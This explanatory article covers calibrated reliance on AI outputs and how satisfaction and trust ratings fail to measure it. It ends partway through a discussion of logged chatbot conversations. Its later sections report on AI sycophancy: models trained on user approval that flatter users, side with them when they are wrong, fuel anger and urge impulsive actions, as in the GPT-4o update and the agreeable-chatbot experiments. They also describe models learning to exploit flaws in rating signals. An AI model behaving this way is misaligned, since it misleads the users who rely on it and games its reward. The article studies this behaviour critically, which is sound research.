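# Calibrated reliance on AI outputs: testing comprehension, recognition of uncertainty and authorisation instead of user satisfaction

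## What is calibrated reliance on an AI output?

Calibrated reliance means acting on the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system when it is sound, and holding back when it is wrong or leaves an important question open. The output may be a diagnosis, a forecast, a summary of a file or a letter ready to send. Many researchers call this appropriate reliance. They study it mostly through experiments in which people do a task with help from an AI system, some of it faulty, and the researchers record how people use that help. This matters because organisations often count on a human reviewer to catch a system's mistakes. The reviewer can't do that by accepting every output, and rejecting every output would remove the benefit of using the system.

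The problem is older than chatbots. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that later work often cites, opens with accidents in which people relied too much on automation. Pilots failed to take back control from an autopilot that was about to crash their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted for 24 hours before running aground. The review also describes the opposite failure, in which paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of the potential benefit. Parasuraman and Riley had named both failures in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation when the assumptions behind it do not hold, and disuse is rejecting automation that could have helped. Research on explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their outputs) now equates misuse with overreliance and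 disuse with underreliance, as in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026).

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They borrow a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances permit. In this scheme, they write, "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

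Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give an everyday example. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best course available. Another customer may trust the adviser in general and decide that this particular piece of advice is wrong. The distinction also determines how researchers collect their data: people have to report their trust, usually on a rating scale, whereas their reliance shows in what they do with the advice, as Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Are You Really Sure?*

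Lee and See describe trust as well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Trust can also be more or less specific. If a lawyer trusts a tool to find a clause in a long contract but not to notice that a page is missing, Lee and See would describe that trust as high in functional specificity. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, applies these ideas to lawyers' professional duties. Understanding a tool's limits corresponds to calibration, checking in proportion to the task corresponds to functional specificity, and reviewing before relying corresponds to the decision to accept or override each output.

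Calibrated reliance concerns the decision whether to rely on a particular output, and well-calibrated trust does not guarantee a good decision. A user who correctly believes that a tool is right nine times in ten still has to judge whether this output is correct. The literature often blurs trust and reliance, and *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points to one reason: researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow an AI system's predictions, although the concepts are distinct. Psychologists also speak of confidence calibration, the agreement between how sure people say they are of their own answers and how often those answers are right.

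### What makes reliance calibrated

Lee and See use the term "appropriate reliance" in their subtitle, but Schemmer and colleagues observe that they never define it explicitly and instead give misuse and disuse as examples of its absence. Some later automation researchers defined reliance as appropriate when it produces the best joint performance of person and machine. On this view, if the automation is right 99% of the time and the person 50% of the time, the person should always rely on it.

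Whether that advice is good depends on the kind of errors the system makes. Schemmer and colleagues separate random errors, which have no pattern that a person could detect, from systematic ones, which a person may be able to recognise. If every error is random, a user who cares only about accuracy does best by always following the more accurate party. If some errors are recognisable, the user can do better by judging each case than by always following one party. Much recent work therefore defines appropriate reliance case by case, as agreeing with the AI when its recommendation is correct and disagreeing when it is incorrect. Fok and Weld (2023) call this a common definition in *In Search of Verifiability*, but warn that the literature has not settled what the term means.

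Under the case-by-case definition, users can make two errors. Overreliance is accepting an output that the user should have rejected or questioned, and underreliance is rejecting one that the user should have accepted. The same person can make both errors on different outputs, which their average acceptance rate won't show. Schemmer and colleagues score reliance case by case, but they call it "appropriate reliance" only if the person does better with the advice than either the person or the AI would do alone.

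Judging reliance by whether the AI was correct can fault a user for a reasonable decision. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, reproduces a thought experiment from Fok and Weld in which people are right 60% of the time on some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure user follows the AI, which turns out to be wrong. The user relied inappropriately if graded by outcome, but did the right thing if graded by strategy, that is, by what they could reasonably expect beforehand. The strategy grade seems fairer to the user when nobody could have found the error, but it is less convincing when the file contained evidence of the problem and the user had the chance to look.

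Researchers also choose what to compare people's behaviour with. Ma and colleagues describe studies that call reliance appropriate when people follow the AI more often as its stated confidence rises. This measure fails when the AI is confidently wrong. Other studies they describe, including their own, compare people's decisions with the correct answer.

Neither measure fully covers generative AI. Passi and colleagues note that most studies assume a known right answer and treat an output as wholly right or wholly wrong, but a generated summary may be partly right or may address a question with no readily available answer. According to *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who seek health information from a chatbot often know too little medicine to verify the reply, so the important decision may be whether to ask one at all.

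Users can also do more than accept or reject an output. Lee and See conceded that reliance is often a matter of degree and that they treated it as on or off to keep the discussion manageable. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a theoretical paper on managers' decisions, describes calibrated reliance as distinguishing which contributions warrant acceptance, checking, modification or rejection. Checking is often the right response to an output that leaves a question unresolved, but an experiment with only "accept" and "reject" buttons cannot record it.

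### Two experimental procedures

In the concurrent procedure, which some papers call AI-first, the participant sees the task and the AI's answer together and decides whether to accept that answer. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), which models how AI assistance influences decisions, describes a version that shows the AI's confidence next to its recommendation.

In the sequential procedure, the participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and may then revise their answer. Researchers took the procedure from older work on advice between people and still call it the judge-advisor system. The "judge" makes the decision and the "advisor" gives the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. The participant reads a person's profile, makes a yes-or-no prediction about them and rates their own confidence on a seven-point scale. The AI's prediction then appears with a plain-language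 explanation, and the participant has to pick out the features the explanation highlighted, which shows whether they read it. Finally, the participant makes a second prediction and rates their confidence again.

Schemmer and colleagues used the same design with hotel reviews, some genuine and some fabricated. Participants first classified each review on their own, then saw the AI's classification and could change their answer. The AI was right about 86% of the time on such reviews, but the researchers chose the 16 test reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. At its usual accuracy, each participant would have seen only two or three mistakes, too few to show much about how people handle bad advice.

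Without a first answer, researchers cannot tell whether a participant who agrees with correct advice was persuaded by it or already held that view. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. Switching from a correct answer to wrong advice is overreliance, and keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice is underreliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used the sequential procedure and four used the concurrent one, so at least two used both.

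Asking for a first answer also changes the situation under study, because people who have already worked through the material and committed to a view may treat the advice differently from people who haven't. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) therefore treats "human-first" decision-making as both a research method and a way of working that designers can adopt to curb overreliance. Many office tools instead show a summary before the user has opened any documents. For those tools, the concurrent procedure is closer to real use, but researchers learn less from it about what the user would have concluded alone.

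### One contract, three outcome measures

A hypothetical case shows what a researcher can ask about a single output. A company wants to end its contract with a supplier. An AI tool reads the contract file, reports a notice period of 60 days and drafts a termination letter on that basis. The letter will be sent as soon as the user approves it. The signed contract does set a 60-day period, but the file also contains an amendment that raises it to 90 days, and the amendment's signature page is missing. Both parties may have signed the amendment and someone lost the page while scanning, or it may never have got beyond a draft. If the amendment is binding, the letter gives 30 days too little notice.

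The tool reports the signed contract accurately, but its report is still not a safe basis for the letter, so neither "correct" nor "incorrect" describes the output well. Three questions show how a user has handled it.

The first outcome measure is factual comprehension, which tests whether the user knows what notice period the signed contract sets. The answer is 60 days, and the researcher can score it against a key. The second is ambiguity recognition, which tests whether the user notices that the documents in the file do not settle which period applies. This is unresolved uncertainty, a question that cannot be answered from the available material. The last is authorisation, the user's decision about a step with consequences, which here is whether to send the letter, refuse to send it, or ask for the signature page first.

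Asking first is the warranted choice here because one message to the supplier or the company's archive may settle the question. Refusing avoids giving too little notice but leaves the contract running and the question open, so a researcher has to decide beforehand whether a refusal earns full credit. An experienced contract manager might propose something else, such as a letter giving 90 days' notice, which satisfies either period. This response counts as modification, which a test with only three buttons would not record.

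Good performance on one measure does not carry over to the others, as four imaginary users show.

| User | Period in the signed contract | Does the file settle which period applies? | Decision on the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 days (right) | Yes (wrong) | Send (wrong) |
| B | 90 days (wrong) | No (right) | Ask for the page (right) |
| C | 60 days (right) | No (right) | Send (wrong) |
| D | 60 days (right) | Yes (wrong) | Ask for the page (right) |

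User A has read the contract and the tool's report accurately but has done nothing further. A comprehension test alone would make A look like a careful reviewer. User B has swapped the two figures, taking 90 days for the original term and 60 for the amendment, but has noticed that a signature page is missing and acts on it. B's error does no harm here, but it could if B is next asked to summarise the contract for a colleague.

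User C knows everything in the file and approves the letter anyway. C may think that an unsigned amendment probably does not count, want to finish the task before the weekend, or assume that the legal department will look at the letter again. Questions about C's understanding would not reveal the approval or the reason for it. Similarly, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* argues that users must both recognise when a system is unreliable and adapt their reliance accordingly; C has done only the first. Asking whether C liked the tool or considered it trustworthy would not reveal what C did with the letter either.

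User D is the hardest to interpret. D missed the problem but chose the right action, perhaps because D asks for another document before every letter. On this file, that habit looks like good judgment. A companion file with the same contract and letter but no amendment would reveal it. In that file the 60-day period stands, so sending the letter is warranted, and a user who still holds it back is underrelying. The companion file also tests users who, like B and C, reported that the documents leave the period open, because a user who reports this about every file has not recognised the problem in this one.

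## Why can users' ratings not show that reliance is calibrated?

Shymanski, Brue and Sen observe in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) that many studies of explainable AI judge an explanation by asking users how satisfied they are with it. A questionnaire takes a few minutes, and the researcher needs no answer key. It produces a satisfaction rating, which is a user's report of how much they liked an output, explanation or interface, or a trust rating, which is a user's report of how far they trust a system. Neither rating records what the user did with any particular output.

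### What the questionnaires ask

| Questionnaire | What users rate | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | How well they feel they understand an AI system from its explanation | "This explanation of how the [tool] works is satisfying." |
| System Usability Scale | How easy a product is to use | "I felt very confident using the system." |
| Trust scale by Jian and colleagues | How far they trust an automated system | "I can trust the system." |

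In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) built the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which has eight statements that users rate from one to five. They define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system. The researchers asked 35 practitioners at a meeting on explainable AI whether each statement was essential to measuring satisfaction. Eight volunteers then rated good explanations and deliberately poor ones. The good ones scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p < .05). The researchers were checking whether the scale measures satisfaction, and did not test whether people who report more satisfaction go on to make better decisions.

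Researchers still use the scale. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) pairs it with a trust questionnaire, and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reproduces all eight statements. The last statement comes closest to measuring calibrated reliance, because users rate whether the explanation lets them judge when they should and should not trust the tool. But the rating is still the user's opinion of their own judgment. User A, who overlooked the missing signature page in the contract file and sent the termination letter, could sincerely agree with the statement.

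The System Usability Scale dates from 1986 and covers products of every kind, so none of its ten statements mentions advice or mistakes in advice. *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2014), a guide on a US government website, recommends it partly because positive and negative statements alternate, which makes people think about each answer. The guide also describes the results as very reliable, even when a team changes the wording. However, according to HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), a university catalogue entry, the original publication reported no measure of reliability or test of validity. Even if better evidence showed that the scores are consistent, they could still be unrelated to whether users catch errors.

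Trust questionnaires contain more direct questions about the system. Hoffman and colleagues describe the scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000 as one of the most widely used. It includes positive statements such as the one in the table and negative ones such as "I am wary of the system." Hoffman and colleagues also reproduce a scale by Madsen and Gregor with a group of items on "faith", including one about believing the system's advice even without knowing for certain that it is correct. Agreeing with that item raises the trust score, although it may reflect a habit of accepting advice unchecked.

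*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) tests how well Jian and colleagues' trust scale works for AI. Some participants saw an AI system that performed without failures, and others saw one that failed. This comparison can show whether trust scores respond to a system's overall performance. To test whether users know which outputs are wrong, a study would need to show them a single system that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

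### What a rating leaves out

Reliance is calibrated when a user accepts sound outputs and rejects unsound ones, so a researcher needs to know which outputs the user accepted and which were sound. Suppose two users each review 20 AI summaries, of which ten are sound and ten contain a serious mistake. Both users then rate their trust in the tool at 4 out of 5.

| User | Sound summaries accepted | Faulty summaries accepted | Trust rating |
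|---|---|---|---|
| E | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| F | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 5 |

Each user accepted ten summaries, so even their overall acceptance rates are identical. But E accepted 90% of the sound summaries and 10% of the faulty ones, a gap of 80 percentage points. F accepted half of each, so the gap is zero, no better than chance. The gap is a simple measure of discrimination, which is how well a user's acceptances separate sound outputs from unsound ones. Nobody can calculate it from the ratings, because a score of 4 does not show which summaries were faulty or which ones the user accepted. Conversely, two users who make exactly the same decisions may give different ratings because one is harder to please.

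A rating could still serve as a proxy for calibrated reliance if people who are better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones also tended to give higher ratings. To find out, a researcher has to record which outputs people accept, compare those decisions with an answer key and check whether people who decide better give higher ratings. The comparison with the answer key already measures reliance directly for that study. Using ratings alone in the next study assumes that the same link holds for other users, tasks and kinds of mistake.

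A higher rating may not be good news either. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust and satisfaction only where the increase is justified. If a tool misreads one contract in three, an explanation that makes this plain should lower users' trust. So if trust rises after a redesign, the design team can't call that an improvement without knowing how well the tool performs. Trust may also rise for reasons unrelated to performance. Raees and Papangelis point out that when a system agrees with someone, they might trust it highly without properly assessing its advice.

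Adding more rating questions does not solve the problem. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyses ratings of explanations in 30 scenarios. Explanations that scored high on satisfaction also tended to score high on completeness, consistency, feasibility and trust, possibly because people form a general impression and express it in every answer. More questions may measure that impression more precisely, but they still don't show which AI outputs were correct.

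### The Social Security experiment

Shymanski and colleagues tested whether ratings can distinguish an explanation that teaches people something from one that only looks like an explanation. They call the second kind "placebic", a term from a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues on how people respond to empty reasons.

The task was about when to claim Social Security, the US public pension. People who start claiming later receive higher monthly payments, but for fewer years. Participants saw details of hypothetical individuals and couples, such as their expected lifespan and basic benefit, and chose the age at which each person should start claiming. An online calculator supplied the best answers, so the researchers could score each choice by how many years it was off.

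The researchers recruited 189 people in the United States and divided them into three groups of 63. Everyone worked through ten practice scenarios and saw the best answer after each one. The first group received no explanation of the answer. The second received an empty explanation, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this person. The third received an informative explanation of the same answer, for example that claiming later is worthwhile because this person has a long lifespan and waiting raises the monthly payment. All three groups then completed ten test scenarios without help and earned a bonus for accurate choices.

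| Explanations received | Average error in practice | Average error on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Empty | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Informative | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

On the test, the informative group made significantly smaller errors than the group with empty explanations (p = .0025), but its advantage over the group with no explanations was not significant (p = .07). The informative group also earned significantly larger bonuses than both the empty group (p = .0075) and the group with no explanations (p = .036). The two measures weigh mistakes differently, because any choice that was at least four years off earned nothing, however large the error. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that informative explanations taught people more than empty ones, and weaker evidence that they taught people more than the correct answers alone.

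Empty explanations gave no detectable benefit. Shymanski and colleagues compared the group given empty explanations with the group given none, using an equivalence test, which checks whether two groups differ by less than a margin chosen in advance. The groups were equivalent on both errors and bonuses.

After the test, participants answered a survey on a seven-point scale. All three groups rated the practice section. Those who had received explanations also rated how much the explanations had helped them and how satisfied they were with the AI agent, using statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent". Satisfaction with the agent was almost the same whether its explanations were informative or empty. An equivalence test with a margin of half a point narrowly supported this (p = .048).

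For the other two ratings, the researchers found neither a significant difference nor equivalence between the two kinds of explanation. Both ratings slightly favoured the informative explanations, and a larger study might have confirmed a difference. Therefore, only the ratings of satisfaction with the agent support the claim that users were equally satisfied.

Some ratings did track individual performance. Participants with smaller test errors gave higher ratings to the practice section (a correlation of −.39, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none) and to the helpfulness of the explanations (−.32). Satisfaction with the agent was not significantly correlated with error (−.07). But participants saw their error and bonus after every test choice, before filling in the survey, and knowing how well they had done may explain part of the link. By contrast, someone who approves AI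 summaries at work may not learn which ones were wrong for months, if ever.

The experiment also measures learning, not reliance. The answers participants saw were always the best according to the calculator, so nobody had to decide whether to accept advice that might be wrong. The experiment shows that one common rating did not reflect a real difference in what people learned from explanations, but it does not show how they would have handled a faulty recommendation.

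### The chess study

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, the same group (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reported a similar pattern with chess puzzles. They recruited online workers who knew the rules and gave them up to ten practice puzzles and five test puzzles. The puzzles involved forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece can't safely move because it shields a more valuable one. After a wrong move in practice, an AI agent recommended the right one. Some participants got no explanation, some an empty one ("This move is the most advantageous"), and some an informative one ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn").

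The researchers scored each attempt by combining the number of moves and the number of seconds it took:

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

A higher score therefore means a faster solution with fewer mistakes. On the test puzzles, the average score was 0.129 after informative explanations, 0.102 after empty ones and 0.110 after none. The informative group scored significantly higher than the empty group (p = .024), but again did not score significantly higher than the group with no explanations. None of the three survey ratings differed significantly between groups.

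This is weaker evidence than the Social Security experiment. The researchers discarded attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes, which left 208 of 371 test attempts, from 70 people. Many of the discarded attempts were failures, and explanations might affect whether people fail, so the filter may have changed the comparison. The survey groups had only about 30 people each, so finding no significant difference does not establish that satisfaction was equal.

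During practice, the group given empty explanations scored significantly higher than the group given no explanations. The first group's average then dropped by about a fifth on the test, when the agent's recommendations were no longer available. Someone who saw only the practice scores could have concluded that the empty explanations were working.

### Trust in an AI system and detection of its mistakes

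*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which a simulated AI sometimes gave wrong recommendations. Participants saw photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The AI recommended an answer and explained it in one of two ways. A deductive explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. An inductive explanation showed four photographs of meals that the AI had classed as similar, and left users to draw their own conclusion.

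The 65 people who received explanations saw both lists of ingredients and photographs. They trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (an average of 3.68 out of 5, against 3.44 with photographs), and 63% preferred that version. When the AI's recommendation was right, people answered about equally well with either. When it was wrong, they reached the correct answer 63% of the time with photographs and 48% of the time with lists. A company choosing by trust ratings would have picked the explanation with which people missed more of the AI's mistakes. The researchers report the same main results from a second, almost identical experiment.

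The researchers also warn against relying on tests of understanding alone. In a separate experiment, 183 people had to predict what the AI would decide, a common way to test whether people understand a system. They predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation, so the test did not reveal the difference that appeared when people made their own decisions. Participants in this experiment also trusted the version with photographs more, the reverse of the earlier preference.

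Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People predicting the AI's decision must study its explanation, whereas people judging the meal themselves can skip it. When 11 people did the meal task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, as in the prediction experiment. Talking through each decision may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

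Trust ratings may instead reflect how readily people accept advice in general. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to review an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. Half the verdicts were wrong, and participants could use each verdict or do more research. Those who trusted the system more followed it more often (a correlation of .43) and reported using the underlying evidence less often (−.29). Someone who accepts verdicts more readily in general will also accept more wrong ones, so a higher trust score alone does not indicate better judgment.

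However, the link between trust and following the AI needs checking. Warren and colleagues also report the correlation within each of the experiment's three groups, and it is negative in all three. Such a reversal can occur when groups differ greatly, but the researchers found no significant differences between the groups in trust or in use of the AI's verdicts, so one set of figures may have the wrong sign. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) relabels the trust scale "subjective reliance" but reports identical overall correlations, so it does not appear to be an independent confirmation.

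### The case for ratings

Ratings do matter, because people who dislike a tool enough to avoid it will lose the benefit of its sound outputs. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most direct way to evaluate an AI system together with its users may be to see how easily people can be persuaded to adopt it. They recall that developers of early medical systems added explanations after finding that doctors would not accept a computer's diagnosis on faith. But they note that many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations and adopt a system because of them. A tool may therefore spread among people who can't recognise its mistakes. Moreover, Hoffman and colleagues propose measuring people's choices, which a favourable rating only predicts.

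A low rating can show that a display is tiring or annoying. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment in which more complex explanations left users less satisfied. In the chess study, the rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever the agent gave an explanation, and the researchers suspect that this irritated people. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that "cognitive forcing" designs, which make users think before they accept advice, may reduce overreliance but require more effort. Such a design may still be working if users rate it poorly, but its developers should expect some users to look for a way round it.

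Ratings and performance sometimes agree. In the meal experiment, people who received explanations of either kind trusted the AI more than people who received only its recommendations, and they also answered more questions correctly (74% against 68%). In the fact-checking study, participants rated explanations higher when the AI was right (an average of 5.30 on a seven-point scale) than when it was wrong (4.56), without being told which was which. But explanations of wrong verdicts scored above the middle of the scale, and participants used those verdicts 36% of the time.

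Users can also learn how good a system is if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five reasoning questions with an advisor and showed them the correct answer after each conversation. In one experiment, some participants had an AI advisor that was right in all of the first four conversations, and others had one that was right in only two. At the end, the first group rated their advisor's reliability at 5.4 out of 7, and the second group rated theirs at 4.3.

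Judging the advisor's record fairly did not protect participants from its next mistake. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always argued against the participant's answer and was right only about half the time. Participants whose AI advisor had a perfect record adopted its position in 90% of these conversations, so they must have accepted most of its false claims.

Ratings from experts may be more informative. Shymanski and colleagues cite a review which found satisfaction ratings more useful when they come from people who know the subject, and they caution that their own results apply to people who don't. An experienced pensions adviser can check a recommendation, so the adviser's rating may partly reflect whether the recommendation was right. A researcher who wants to rely on such ratings still has to show that the experts noticed the mistakes.

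### What a rating can support

Hoffman and colleagues recommend using their satisfaction scale alongside tests of users' understanding, their trust and reliance, and the performance of the person and the AI together. They treat it as a hypothesis that satisfying explanations improve understanding, which then leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Buçinca and colleagues likewise conclude that ratings should complement performance measures. How much a rating can contribute depends on the claim being made.

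| Claim | What a rating contributes | What else the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Users prefer one display to another | Direct evidence for the task they did | A task close to real use, since preferences can reverse |
| Users find the tool tiring | Direct evidence of how they feel | Time taken, if the claim concerns their actual workload |
| People will adopt the tool | A reason to expect it | Records of whether they do |
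| Users understand the output | Evidence that they feel they do | Answers scored against a key |
| Users' trust is justified | Their level of trust | The tool's accuracy on the same kind of task |
| Users rely on the tool in a calibrated way | A possible explanation of their decisions | Decisions on outputs known to be sound or unsound |

Ratings are more useful when users rate each output and the researcher knows which outputs are sound. The researcher can then check whether users rate sound outputs higher than faulty ones, as in the fact-checking study. Even if they do, they may not act in line with their ratings.

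Ratings can also help explain a decision the researcher has already recorded. Suppose two people, like user C, see the problem but approve the termination letter anyway. If one reports high trust in the tool, they may well have expected it to have dealt with the amendment, and showing them its past mistakes might help. If the other reports low trust, the cause is probably something else, and a warning about the tool's accuracy would change little.

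## What do approval ratings reward in deployed chatbots?

Companies that run chatbots collect far more approval ratings than any user study can, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to each reply. They use these ratings to train new versions of a model and to decide whether a version is ready for release. Misleading ratings in a user study may lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about a system, but in training they can change how the system behaves.

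### From a thumbs-up to a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. Developers take a model already trained on a large body of data, train it further on examples of ideal responses, and then apply reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals may measure whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

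Nobody has rated the new responses that a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) first records each reaction as 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. It uses a heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. The emoji was chosen because it was common enough to supply sufficient data, easy to interpret, and correlated with longer-term measures such as whether users kept using the chatbot, but none of these criteria concerns whether the reply was correct.

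Other feedback consists of pairwise preferences, in which a person sees two responses and picks the better one. As *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains, developers look for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In a common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

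P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose that in 60% of comparisons, raters choose the response that agrees with the user, although the two responses are otherwise equally good. The fitted reward for the agreeable response is then about 0.4 higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40). If the system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, it will pick the agreeable one whenever the responses are otherwise equal, even though raters preferred it only 60% of the time.

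Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined a set of human preference data from the AI company Anthropic in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that training towards such preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness. Researchers call the tendency to flatter or agree too readily sycophancy.

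Ratings can also favour responses that leave out doubt. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper by the developers of a chatbot in public use, reports that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but reacted to the concrete answer later. Models trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over questions. In the contract example, a tool that first asks whether both parties signed the amendment might get no reaction, while one that immediately writes a finished letter gets a thumbs-up.

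The developers found other biases. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and friendly farewells are common. The share of positive ratings also differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict ratings by recognising the activity without assessing the response. In a small study, ranking versions of the chatbot by predicted thumbs-ups had given much the same order as the developers' main reward model. But a signal that works for comparing finished versions may fail in training, because the chatbot can learn to exploit the signal's flaws. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using these predictions as a direct training target and kept them only as an extra score for ranking candidate responses.

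### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. OpenAI writes that the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users.

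OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses. This is a developer's explanation of its own product, and OpenAI reported no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. The explanation supports the claim that user approval contributed to the problem, but not that it was the only cause.

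Approval also played a part in the decision to release the update. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it. The results suggested users liked it, and the company's automated tests generally looked good too. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

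If users reward agreement, training a model on their approval can make it agree more, and using their approval in a release test can make that change look like an improvement. The expert testers' doubts were vague but free of this bias. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and may block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user metrics look good.

### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

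In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how agreeable replies affect people's judgment. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

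The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two (804 and 801 people), participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four such disputes. They read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and answered a questionnaire.

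In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, report that they instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeable version compared with the critical one, in scale points. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

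| What participants rated | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
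| Likelihood of coming back for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these effects were statistically significant, and because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the difference between the versions caused them. Participants' messages to the other person were also more likely to contain an apology or an admission of fault after a critical reply (75%) than after an agreeable one (50%). Cheng and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, and they did not follow participants to see whether anyone actually apologised.

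In the imagined disputes, agreeable replies moved participants away from the forum's verdict, so their judgment became worse by that standard. The live chat had no such standard, because nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts and the critical version disapproved of their actions whatever they had done. Agreement made participants in the live chat surer of themselves, but some may have been in the right, so the experiment does not show that it made them less accurate.

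None of the experiments included a neutral reply, because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval. So participants may have liked the agreeable version, disliked the other one for condemning them, or both. Either way, a company comparing the two by their ratings would choose the agreeable version.

The second experiment also measured people's opinion of a reply separately from its influence on them. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. Participants rated the supposed AI replies lower for quality and trust. This did not mean that they had discounted the advice, because the label had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

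### Ratings in logged Claude conversations

Logs record how people rate conversations they started for their own purposes. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for what they call disempowerment potential. The term covers conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, or in which users could hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. In one pattern, users asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest and apparently sent its messages word for word.

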